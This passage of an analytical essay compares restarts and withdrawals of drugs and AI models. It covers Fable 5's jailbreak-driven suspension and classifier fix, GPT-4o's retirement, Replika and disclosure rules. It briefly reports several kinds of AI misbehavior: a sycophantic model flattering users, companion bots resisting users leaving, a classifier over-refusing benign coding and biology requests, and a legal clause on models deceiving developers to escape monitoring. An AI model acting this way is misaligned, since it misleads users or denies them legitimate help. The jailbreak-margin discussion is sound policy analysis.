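Mythos 5 was restored first, although it had fewer safeguards. Officials could approve its users one by one, whereas Fable 5 had to be safe in the hands of anyone who signed up. The TOUCH program similarly made up for a danger that remained in the drug by restricting who could get it.

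Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. He cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented by" the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion here means the models ending up in the wrong hands. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1.

### The new safeguard

Anthropic's main fix was a new classifier. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

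Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them should unlock only low-risk work. The company said Amazon's jailbreak had gone no further than this safety margin. It contrasted such minor jailbreaks with universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behavior, and said nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5.

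According to Anthropic, the new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. That is a good result for one known technique, but it can't show how well the classifier stops new ones. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

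The real chance may be much lower, because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason and Anthropic might notice them. The company also said that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the failure rate matters less than how much useful information each failure reveals.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the repair. Their praise, as reported by Anthropic, supports the decision to restore Fable 5. But it also covered the old safeguards, which makes the original suspension order harder to understand. A published report could have shown whether the researchers saw an important difference between the old and new safeguards. The center is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the department that ordered the suspension.

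The repair led to more false alarms for ordinary users. Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions. The biology complaints may have had another cause, because Fable 5 had blocked some biology questions since its launch and the new classifier was aimed at hacking.

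False alarms also harm security, because programmers ask for debugging help partly to find and fix weaknesses. A classifier can't always distinguish their requests from those of attackers looking for the same weaknesses. Anthropic promised to keep refining the classifier.

### What Anthropic promised the government

Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed commitments that went beyond one jailbreak. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The government could restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter.

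Anthropic also said that before releasing a model that advances abilities important to national security, it would let government partners test both the model and its safeguards. It promised staff and computing power for this work and said it would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks. It invited outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and began setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

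These promises could be more useful than the repair, because testing before release can prevent a sudden withdrawal. They also gave the government a role in models unrelated to Amazon's report. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Isaac Harris, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI and national security, told Reuters that there now seemed to be a process for setting standards for US models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* was more critical and called for a predictable process in which companies know the standards in advance. This second view fits the evidence better, because Anthropic knew what it had promised but outsiders had no standard for judging the next model.

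The general problem also remained unsolved at the restart. If the government objected because someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, that was almost certainly still possible on July 1. Officials must have decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, as the FDA did with natalizumab. But the FDA published an estimate of the risk and said what it didn't know.

### The restarts compared

The table applies the four questions to natalizumab and the AI relaunches.

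| Restart | Cause found? | Fix tested by outsiders? | Conditions public? | Use watched afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natalizumab, 2006 | Partly; doctors knew the virus but not who was most at risk | FDA and its advisers reviewed Biogen's data | Yes | Yes, through regular checks on enrolled patients |
| Tay, 2016 (accidental) | Microsoft admitted an oversight but did not explain it | No sign of it | Only a general promise | Microsoft closed the account quickly |
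| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Yes; the Garante listed the missing protections | The Garante relied on OpenAI's note | Yes, in advance | Yes, the investigation continued |
| Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 | Yes | Google described only its own process | Only a general promise | Google collected early users' feedback |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Yes, for the reported jailbreak | Yes, by a government center | Partly, and only afterward | Anthropic must report malicious activity |

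AI companies have an advantage over drug makers in testing a fix. A government laboratory can check a repair like Fable 5's by repeating the attack. The FDA had to judge natalizumab from patients who had already taken it, and no test in 2006 could show what five years of treatment would do.

Drug regulators can monitor what happens after a restart more easily than AI developers can. Doctors in the TOUCH program knew who their patients were and had to examine them every six months. Someone who uses a jailbreak to break into a company has good reason to hide it, and may do the damage on a computer that Anthropic can't see. Reports of malicious activity will therefore miss some cases, and a low number could mean either that the safeguards work or that attackers are careful.

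Monitoring is also more useful when everyone knows what would lead to another stop. Lutnick reserved the right to act if circumstances changed, which could cover almost anything. The government could instead have named a specific trigger, such as a confirmed universal jailbreak, so that Anthropic knew what to look for and its customers knew when they might lose access to the model again.

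## What is owed to people who depend on the product

In 2006, patients asked the FDA's advisers to bring back natalizumab even though they knew it could kill them. Stopping a trial or withdrawing a product can protect future users but hurt the people who already rely on it. They may lose a drug that seemed to be working, the company that maintains their implant, or a chatbot they talk to every evening.

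### Access after a trial

The best-known rule for drugs is in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), a statement of research ethics. Before a trial begins, sponsors and researchers must arrange for participants to keep getting the treatment afterward if they still need it and it was found "beneficial and reasonably safe" in the trial. They must describe these arrangements when they ask for consent. Only a research ethics committee can approve an exception.

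The rule's strength has varied since it entered the Declaration in 2000. The 2000 text said that every participant should be assured of the best treatment the study had identified. According to *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research*, later revisions only required researchers to describe access to treatment in their study plan and consent forms. Companies had argued that they couldn't guarantee access right after a trial, because regulators take time to approve a drug. The 2013 text said that sponsors, researchers and host governments "should" provide for access. The 2024 revision changed this to "must," but added the condition about safety.

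The Declaration has never settled who pays. Palacios (2013) pointed out in *Post-trial access and the new version of the Declaration of Helsinki* that the 2013 version was the first in 49 years to give governments any responsibility. Under the current text, sponsors and researchers make the arrangements, but a health system or a government may provide the treatment. A company could therefore comply by getting a public health service to take over. The MRCT Center's *Ethics Committees Post Trial Continued Access Resource* (2025) calls continued access a shared responsibility, which is reasonable but allows each party to wait for the others to act.

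The Declaration also has little legal force. Britain requires trials to follow the Declaration's principles, but the government's guidance, *Declaration of Helsinki and Clinical Trial Regulations alignment*, notes that the regulations don't make post-trial access a statutory duty. The United States stopped using the Declaration as a reference in its regulations, partly because of the rule on post-trial access. US manufacturers may stop supplying an experimental drug for any reason, according to LexBlog. Brazil, however, has made post-trial access a legal obligation.

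Many sponsors don't plan for patients' access to a treatment after its trial ends. *Who should pay for the continuity of post-trial health care treatments?* cites an analysis of trials on the EU's register, in which 54% of trials in high-income countries and 38% of those in poorer countries had no plan for access afterward. Some companies have their own policies. *Continued Access to Investigational Medicinal Products for Clinical Trial Participants*, which describes Roche's policy, says that taking an effective treatment away from a patient who has no equivalent is considered exploitative and unethical.

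Even a binding version of the rule would seldom help people whose trial stopped early. If the sponsor stopped the trial because of danger, the drug is not reasonably safe. If the money ran out, the trial may never have shown whether the drug was beneficial.

### Amgen and GDNF

In 2004, Amgen halted its trial of GDNF, a protein that promotes the growth of nerve cells, in people with Parkinson's disease. The company said that GDNF did not work and that further treatment could cause permanent harm, according to FDAnews' *Amgen Halts GDNF Study Following Complete Review of Phase II Trial Data*. Some participants were sure that the drug had helped them and said they wanted to accept the risk.

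Two of them, Richard Suthers and Niwana Martin, sued in New York in April 2005 to make Amgen resume supplying the drug, and the judge ruled against them in June. Eight participants in Kentucky brought a similar case, in which Judge Joseph Hood wrote that his father had suffered from Parkinson's and that he understood the patients' desire for a cure. But he concluded that forcing a company to provide a drug it considered potentially harmful would not serve the public interest, as the Los Angeles Times' *Amgen Wins Drug Suit Ruling* reported.

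The patients argued that Amgen had a fiduciary duty to them, meaning a duty to put their interests first. Both courts disagreed, reasoning that Amgen had not chosen the participants, met them or known the details of their conditions, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *People vs Amgen*. An appeals court upheld the Kentucky ruling in March 2006, and the New York plaintiffs withdrew their appeal.

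By this reasoning, the company that could supply GDNF had no duty to the participants, while the doctors who knew them and had duties to them could not supply it. The outcome is still easier to defend than the reasoning, because a court order to keep supplying GDNF would have conflicted with a US sponsor's duty to stop a trial that it considers unreasonably risky.

It is much less clear whether the patients were wrong about the drug. Psychiatric Times' *The Continuing Saga of GDNF and Parkinson Disease* reported that the brain of a participant who had died showed sprouting nerve fibers and signs of dopamine production, the function that Parkinson's destroys. That suggests GDNF had an effect in one person's brain, but it doesn't show that the person moved or felt better because of it. Patients who know they have had an experimental brain treatment often improve for a while whether or not it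 works.

### Implants that outlast their makers

A drug eventually leaves the body after a patient loses access to it, but an abandoned implant may remain there after it stops working. Second Sight sold the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave some blind people a limited form of vision, and then ceased nearly all operations. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* warns that when such companies fail, nonfunctional devices stay inside patients. Second Sight's business later re-emerged as Cortigent, which is testing a different implant that works in the brain, but this does little for someone whose Argus II needs a spare part.

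Patients can also lose support after a trial of deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes in the brain to treat conditions such as severe depression. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, insurers may refuse to pay for maintenance because the device is still experimental, and the manufacturer may stop making compatible parts or close. When a battery runs out, a patient whom no other treatment had helped may become severely ill again.

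*The ethics of explantation* cites a depression trial in which participants who had improved could keep their implants only if they or a donor paid. The project would pay for surgery to remove the device or for a rechargeable battery, though most sponsors reportedly pay for neither. Joseph Fins, a medical ethicist, has proposed a rule of non-abandonment that would require investigators and sponsors to provide continuing care to people with implants and cover its cost. The rule would make trials more expensive and might prevent some of them. But sponsors can estimate the cost of batteries before the first operation, and participants can't easily switch to another manufacturer once they have an implant.

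### Trials that lost their grants in 2025

Between February 28 and August 15, 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended grants for 383 of the 11,008 clinical trials it was funding, or about 1 in 30. Infectious disease trials were hit hardest, with more than 14% losing grants, according to Axios' *NIH cuts impacted 74,000 clinical trial patients* (2025). The cuts followed a Trump administration drive to reduce spending and end research that did not match its priorities, and were not a response to harm in the trials.

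The widely quoted figure of 74,000 participants covers only the 43 trials that had finished recruiting but were still running, according to MedPath's *NIH Grant Terminations Disrupt 383 Clinical Trials Affecting Over 74,000 Participants* (2025). More than a third of the 383 trials were still recruiting, so the total number of people affected was probably higher. However, Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH Research Grant Terminations Disrupted Nearly 400 Active Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that 36% of the trials had already finished collecting data. Some of the 74,000 may also have been in follow-up and no longer receiving treatment. The NIH later restored some of the grants, according to HealthDay's *NIH Grant Terminations Leave Thousands Without Access to Care, Study Finds* (2025).

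Anupam Jena of Harvard Medical School, who helped count the trials, told Axios that the terminations had broken a commitment to participants. People accept the risks of a trial partly because the results may help others. If the trial ends halfway for lack of money, they may have taken those risks without anyone learning anything. Amgen's participants, by contrast, got a reason that concerned the drug.

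### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During the launch, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

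In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch from the restored model, or any other model the user had picked, to a different one in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. This was somewhat like a partial hold, because the model stayed available but OpenAI restricted the use that worried it most.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If OpenAI calculated that share from the more than 800 million weekly users it had reported in the autumn, it would be about 800,000 people. The percentage may understate how many people wanted GPT-4o, because users who didn't pay had been unable to choose it since August.

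Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own replacements. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. The newest remaining version was from November 2024, so it lacked more than a year of changes that users might have grown used to.

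### What happened to Replika's users

The best evidence on how people react to such changes comes from Replika, an app whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to minors. The company responded by removing sexual roleplay for users everywhere, and chatbots that had flirted the day before now changed the subject. Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

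*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. The share of posts containing words linked to mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, or from 4 posts to 63. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention services.

These counts show that the community was in distress, but not how many users were distressed, because people who were content had less reason to post. The word lists are also crude. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to be about serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, though 32 linked it to the changes in Replika.

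The same researchers then ran an experiment with 320 users of AI companions. They asked some participants to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested in them. These participants rated their expected mourning at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those who imagined an update that changed nothing. The rating for the cold update fell to 39 if the company also offered the old version back. An imagined loss may feel different from a real one, but the result suggests that the option to go back reduces distress without removing it.

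### Who objected to losing GPT-4o, and why

Attachment was only part of the reaction to GPT-4o's removal. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed a bond with the model and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks; some did both. Posts that used words such as "forced" were much more likely to discuss users' rights but no more likely to express grief, though only 31 posts used such words. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI had made the change, and advance notice might have reduced it.

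Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. About 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as more notice or a better substitute, and 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet finished checking its demand labels against human judgment, so the percentages may change.

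Neither collection is representative of ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each on average. But users who stay quiet may still be distressed. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that people who grieve for an AI get little sympathy and may play down their distress because they expect to be judged. A company that surveys its users after retiring a model could miss these people.

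### What providers promise and what the law requires

The clearest promises are to businesses. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws most models from its API, but ChatGPT's users had 15 days to prepare for losing GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, institutions can also turn on some older models for a limited time while they adapt. Putting businesses first makes commercial sense because a broken program can stop a company's work, but it gave someone who had confided in GPT-4o every night for a year less time to prepare than a firm that used it to sort invoices.

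Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, which is more than a patient with an obsolete implant can count on. But users can't talk to a model that is only in storage, and the promise doesn't oblige Anthropic to run it again. Users might also want their old conversations back, which the weights don't contain.

Some users posting under #keep4o asked for more, including the release of GPT-4o's weights. Releasing them would give users permanent access, which is a poor choice for a model whose maker thinks it encourages unhealthy reliance.

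Help with leaving is the least developed promise. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no major companion platform had deliberately designed an ending for its users. Users interviewed or surveyed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that resisted their attempts to leave, and the paper's first recommendation is to let people go.

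The law more readily lets consumers cancel a changed product than keep the original. The European Union's 2019 directive on digital content lets a company change a digital service if the contract gives a valid reason for doing so. Consumers can usually cancel without charge if the change makes the service significantly worse for them, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. A refund is a sensible remedy for a bad word processor, but it would have meant little to the student who had lost a "friend."

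American users who sued over a withdrawn model would have to contend with the GDNF rulings, which might not fit their case. The courts stressed that Amgen had never met the trial participants and did not know their medical details. A chatbot company deals with its users directly and may hold thousands of their most private messages. A court could still refuse to order continued access, for instance because the company considers the model harmful, but it would be harder to say that the company had no direct relationship with its users.

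### When the dependence is the harm

OpenAI has said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. If so, the people who most wanted GPT-4o back may have included those it was harming most. A company in this position can keep the model available or withdraw it, either gradually or at once.

The case for keeping GPT-4o available starts with its users' own judgment. Several in Lai's collection said that it had eased their depression or anxiety, and an outsider can't easily tell them they are wrong. Adults are also free to keep relationships that are bad for them. A company that treats every protest as a symptom of dependence risks reasoning in a circle and never having to answer the objections. Many of the protesters just wanted a tool that suited their work.

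A duty to keep a model running for as long as people are attached to it would reward products for creating attachment, because the models best at it would be the hardest to retire. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that a bond with an AI companion shouldn't imply an endless commitment, and describes users who felt guilty about deleting one. The Declaration of Helsinki sets a similar limit by promising trial participants only treatments that have proved beneficial and reasonably safe.

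A clean stop ends the exposure immediately, which matters most if the model is encouraging someone's delusions or plans for suicide. It may also help people accept the loss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied about 800 Reddit posts on the end of AI relationships and found that users who thought they could get their companion back often tried repeatedly to repair it. Those who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. It is unclear whether seeing the loss as final helped them do so, because people who were less attached may also have found it easier to accept that the companion was gone.

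This seems to contradict the Replika experiment, in which the option to go back reduced mourning. The two findings could both be true if the effect depends on whether the option is real. People who can restore the old version get what they want, but people who have only heard a rumor that the company might relent keep waiting. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 probably comforted paying users. They probably also learned from it that protest could bring a model back, which may have made the final retirement harder to believe.

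The case for gradual withdrawal comes from medicine. Doctors usually lower the dose in steps when they take a patient off prednisone, a steroid, after months of treatment. The patient's adrenal glands have been making less of a similar hormone and need time to recover, so a sudden stop can be dangerous even if the steroid was also causing harm. The FDA's exception for current patients during a clinical hold has a similar purpose. Doctors don't taper every drug, though. When fialuridine was destroying patients' livers, another week at half the dose would only have done more harm.

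It isn't obvious how a company would taper a chatbot the way doctors taper a drug. It might make the model a little less affectionate each week, but the Replika experiment suggests that this could be painful, since users experienced a colder companion as a rejection. Limiting the hours of use would change the relationship less. The company could also close the model to new users first, as partial clinical holds often do with new patients, so that the number of dependent people stops growing.

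Some evidence suggests that many people don't need a taper. Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. The users stopped abruptly and became slightly less lonely. But they had volunteered, knew the break would end and mostly wanted practical help from ChatGPT, unlike someone who considered GPT-4o a partner.

A gradual withdrawal with a fixed end date seems best for most dependent users. The company would announce the date months ahead, admit no new users, let people save their conversations and keep to the date. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more signs of closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves, so a long notice period might also help by letting users choose their own last day. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's paying users six extra months but announced the end date only 15 days ahead.

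An immediate stop is still right when a model is putting people in serious danger, but the company then owes its users more than an error message. After a teenager's suicide, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues supported the ban, but some users described it as "absolute hell." A doctor who had to stop a drug suddenly would watch the patient for withdrawal symptoms. A chatbot company can't examine its users, but it can warn them and their parents what to expect and put them in touch with a person who can help.

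## What the public is told about why

The reason for a stop matters to people who have lost a drug or a chatbot, and to anyone developing a similar one. The FDA sends its written reasons for holding a drug trial only to the sponsor. AI companies choose what to publish about their own withdrawals, and their explanations range from a brief notice to a detailed account of what went wrong.

### Why hold letters stay secret

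The main rule, 21 CFR 312.130, *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), bars the FDA from disclosing that an IND exists unless someone has already made it public. The agency therefore can't announce a hold on a trial that nobody has acknowledged. Even if the trial is public, the confidentiality rules for marketing applications apply to the IND file and generally keep its contents closed until the FDA approves the drug.

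Participants have one narrow right to information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of data and information in an investigational new drug notice*, someone who has received an experimental biological product can ask the FDA for any adverse reaction report about that use. The report may describe their own injury, but not the agency's reason for stopping the trial.

Hiding the existence of INDs protects very little, because companies or third parties have already disclosed about 96% of filings for novel drugs, by the FDA's estimate, according to Studna (2026), in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*. Outsiders depend mostly on the company to learn the reasons for a hold. When Sarepta would not explain how it planned to get its limb-girdle hold lifted, outsiders could not look up the FDA's letter instead.

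A company that sells shares to the public can be punished for hiding a hold, but perhaps not soon enough to help investors. In June 2021 the FDA telephoned Kiromic BioPharma to put two of its programs on hold. Two weeks later the company sold $40 million of stock without disclosing the holds, according to Business Law Today's *Reconciling FDA 'Radical Transparency' and SEC Disclosure Requirements*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US stock markets, announced settled charges against Kiromic and two former executives in December 2024, three and a half years after the call.

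The SEC (2026) announced that the two agencies had agreed on August 31, 2026, on a framework for exchanging information. The law firm Troutman (2026) warned companies that hold letters could now surface in an SEC investigation. That should make another case like Kiromic's easier to catch. But the public still can't read the letters, and the agreement does little for patients in university-run trials, because universities have no shareholders to mislead.

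### What companies left out about rejections

The best evidence on how fully companies report FDA decisions concerns drugs the agency declined to approve. The FDA explains such a decision in a complete response letter, called a "rejection letter" here because a sponsor's answer to a clinical hold is also called a complete response.

In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, and his colleagues compared 61 rejection letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases, statement by statement. The press releases contained only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, or 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reported that in 21% of cases the press release matched nothing in the letter,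 and that for another 18% of letters the company issued no press release.

Some omissions may be harmless, since a letter can include minor points that few investors or patients would care about, but others were serious. Lurie told The Rheumatologist that companies did not mention most findings linking a drug to a higher death rate. When the agency asked for a new clinical trial, companies did not disclose the request roughly 40% of the time, according to the FDA.

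Only people with access to confidential letters could make this comparison. Outsiders can't repeat it for clinical holds, and company announcements about holds may be just as selective.

### The FDA starts to publish rejection letters

In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 rejection letters from 2020 to 2024, starting with those for drugs it had since approved. In September it posted 89 more and promised to publish new letters promptly, including those for drugs it had not approved (FDA).

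The policy has been unstable since then. In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, and the FDA paused publication. The agency later confirmed the pause to Fierce Biotech, then posted 14 new letters days afterwards, in July (Fierce Biotech). At the start of October, the FDA recommitted itself to openness about its decisions in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). By November 12 it appeared to have stopped publishing letters again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

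The legal basis is also uncertain. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA planned to propose a rule in October 2026 ending its presumption that the existence of a marketing application is confidential. The FDA would have less need for such a rule if it already had clear authority.

Publishing the letters may still have changed what companies disclose. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, analysts said companies had become more open because their statements could now be checked against the FDA's letters. One analyst stressed that this was her impression and that she had seen no formal measurement. Repeating Lurie's comparison on letters from before and after July 2025 would test whether companies had become more open.

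Hold letters have not been released. The planned rule covers only rejection letters, and Studna's account of the October roadmap mentions no plan to publish the reasons for holds. In March the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, still described releasing hold letters as a possible later step.

In 2001, after Jesse Gelsinger's death, the FDA proposed publishing safety data and study plans from gene therapy trials and from transplants of animal tissue into people. It argued that these treatments carried special risks, such as infections that could spread to the public, according to BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure*. The agency withdrew the proposal 15 years later (FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies* (2016)). Meanwhile, the FDA's transparency task force had suggested disclosing when an investigational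 new drug application (IND) goes on hold, as BioPharm International's *FDA Seeks Transparency in Data and Decisions* reported.

A later group of outside experts wanted the FDA to summarize, within 10 days, the reasons for any hold related to safety or efficacy. Joseph Ross of Yale, who worked on their report, told RAPS that the agency could do this without a new law. That is plausible, because the FDA can propose to amend 312.130, which is its own regulation.

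### What trial registries show

ClinicalTrials.gov has a field where sponsors explain, in at most 250 characters, why they suspended, terminated or withdrew a study. Readers can't check the explanation against an FDA letter.

Companies that end trials early increasingly cite a business decision, which explains very little. The Priority Review's *Among industry trials that gave a stop reason* (2026), an automated analysis of registry records, found that companies cited a sponsor or business decision for 63.5% of the industry trials that ended early in 2025 with a stated reason, up from 31.5% in 2016. Over the same period, the share attributed to slow enrollment fell from 31.8% to 12.3%. Other sponsors most often cited enrollment, followed by money.

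"Business decision" can mean that a company ran short of cash, bought a competitor's drug or saw disappointing early data. In October 2026 Pfizer used the phrase to explain why it was ending a phase 2 trial of an antibody against an autoimmune blood disorder, and would not say whether it was giving up on the drug (Waldron, 2026, *Pfizer makes 'business decision' to end phase 2 trial of autoimmune drug*). A rival working on the same target could not tell from this whether it had reason to worry about its own drug.

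Safety and lack of effect account for a minority of the reasons given for terminating trials. In 2015 Rebecca Williams and colleagues at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, examined 905 terminated trials that had posted results. About a fifth had stopped because of the trial's own data on safety or effect, and about two-thirds for other reasons, most often slow enrollment. Sponsors who post results may be more open than those who don't, so the shares among all terminated trials could differ.

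Results are often missing too. US law requires sponsors of many trials to post results within a year of collecting the main data, even if the trial ended early. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford found that about 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and about 64% had posted results at all. These figures cover completed trials as well as stopped ones. The law exempts phase 1 trials, so the sponsor of a trial like the one in London would not have to post results.

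### Grading the AI explanations

A useful explanation of a withdrawn AI model would cover the cause, the timeline, the number of people affected, the tests that missed the fault and the remedy. In the table, "yes" means another developer could learn something specific from what the explanation said about the subject, and "partly" means the explanation mentioned the subject but gave little detail. The grades are based on what each organization published around the time of the withdrawal.

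| Explanation | Cause | Timeline | Number affected | Tests missed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Tay, 2016 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta on Galactica, 2022 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Google on Gemini, 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, first post, 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, second post, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
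| US government's letter on Fable 5, 2026 | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI on GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Partly | No | Nobody; not released | Tests caught the fault | Partly |

Microsoft never described the weakness that Tay's abusers had exploited, so other chatbot makers could not check for it. In its notice, Meta only thanked people for trying Galactica and announced the pause. Ross Taylor gave the useful details a year or more later.

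Google explained its pause a day later and gave two specific causes. Any company that had tuned an image generator to show a range of people could therefore test it on historical scenes. But Google did not explain why its own tests had missed the problems.

OpenAI published two posts three days apart. In the first, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training and testing. In the second, it gave the dates of the release and rollback and identified both the training change and the missing launch test. The second post is the best of the seven explanations, although it omits the staff's Slack discussion of the model's sycophancy.

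The government's letter named a type of risk but gave no supporting facts, making it the weakest explanation of a stop that affected so many people. Anthropic said officials had described their evidence to it only verbally. The public could not read even the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later.

The public probably learned more about Fable 5 than it does about most clinical holds, because Anthropic disputed the order openly. A drug company that needs the FDA's approval has good reason to avoid a public dispute.

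OpenAI named the behavior that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but did not explain what in the model's training caused that behavior. Other developers would benefit from that information, since they may be using similar methods.

None of the explanations for withdrawing released models included an estimate of how many people the fault had harmed. OpenAI's first post gave ChatGPT's total number of weekly users, which is how many people might have used the flattering model. To estimate how many it had misled, OpenAI would have had to ask users or study their conversations.

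### What the law requires AI companies to report

Three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to officials.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Officials can enforce it since August 2, 2026 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
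| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |

None of them requires a company to tell the public why it withdrew a model. The EU comes closest, since a provider must report an incident along with possible corrective measures, which could include a withdrawal. But that report goes to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

California exempts incident reports from public records requests. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of them. The summary could show that a type of failure is becoming more common, but users would not learn which model was involved.

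SB 53 also covers only extreme events, including an injury or death after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk." The law defines that risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and greatly raises the catastrophic risk. The law would not have covered Tay, Galactica, Gemini's pictures or the flattering version of GPT-4o. The EU's definition includes serious harm to one person's health, so it might have covered GPT-4o if the flattery had led to such harm.

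SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework to post the new version and a justification within 30 days. It has no such requirement for withdrawing a model, but California could add one without asking companies for a new kind of document. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a company can comply by giving no reason for a withdrawal.

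### When silence is justified

Drug companies' main argument for secrecy is that FDA letters can reveal trade secrets, such as manufacturing methods. The April petition asked for advance notice and ten days to contest what the agency planned to release, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL's Following Citizen's Petition* (2026). That request is reasonable, and the FDA could grant it and still publish the letters. Eva Temkin, a lawyer, went further in RAPS's *Expert*, arguing that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations and may make discussions with sponsors harder.

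Redacting the letters is a more practical obstacle. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who considered publishing rejection letters, wrote that the problem "was never industry objections" but the staff needed to do it. Hold letters would add to that work, since the drug center alone imposes hundreds of holds a year. A short summary of each hold would take much less work to prepare. Other researchers could learn what to look for from a phrase like "liver injury at the highest dose", which doesn't reveal how to make the drug.

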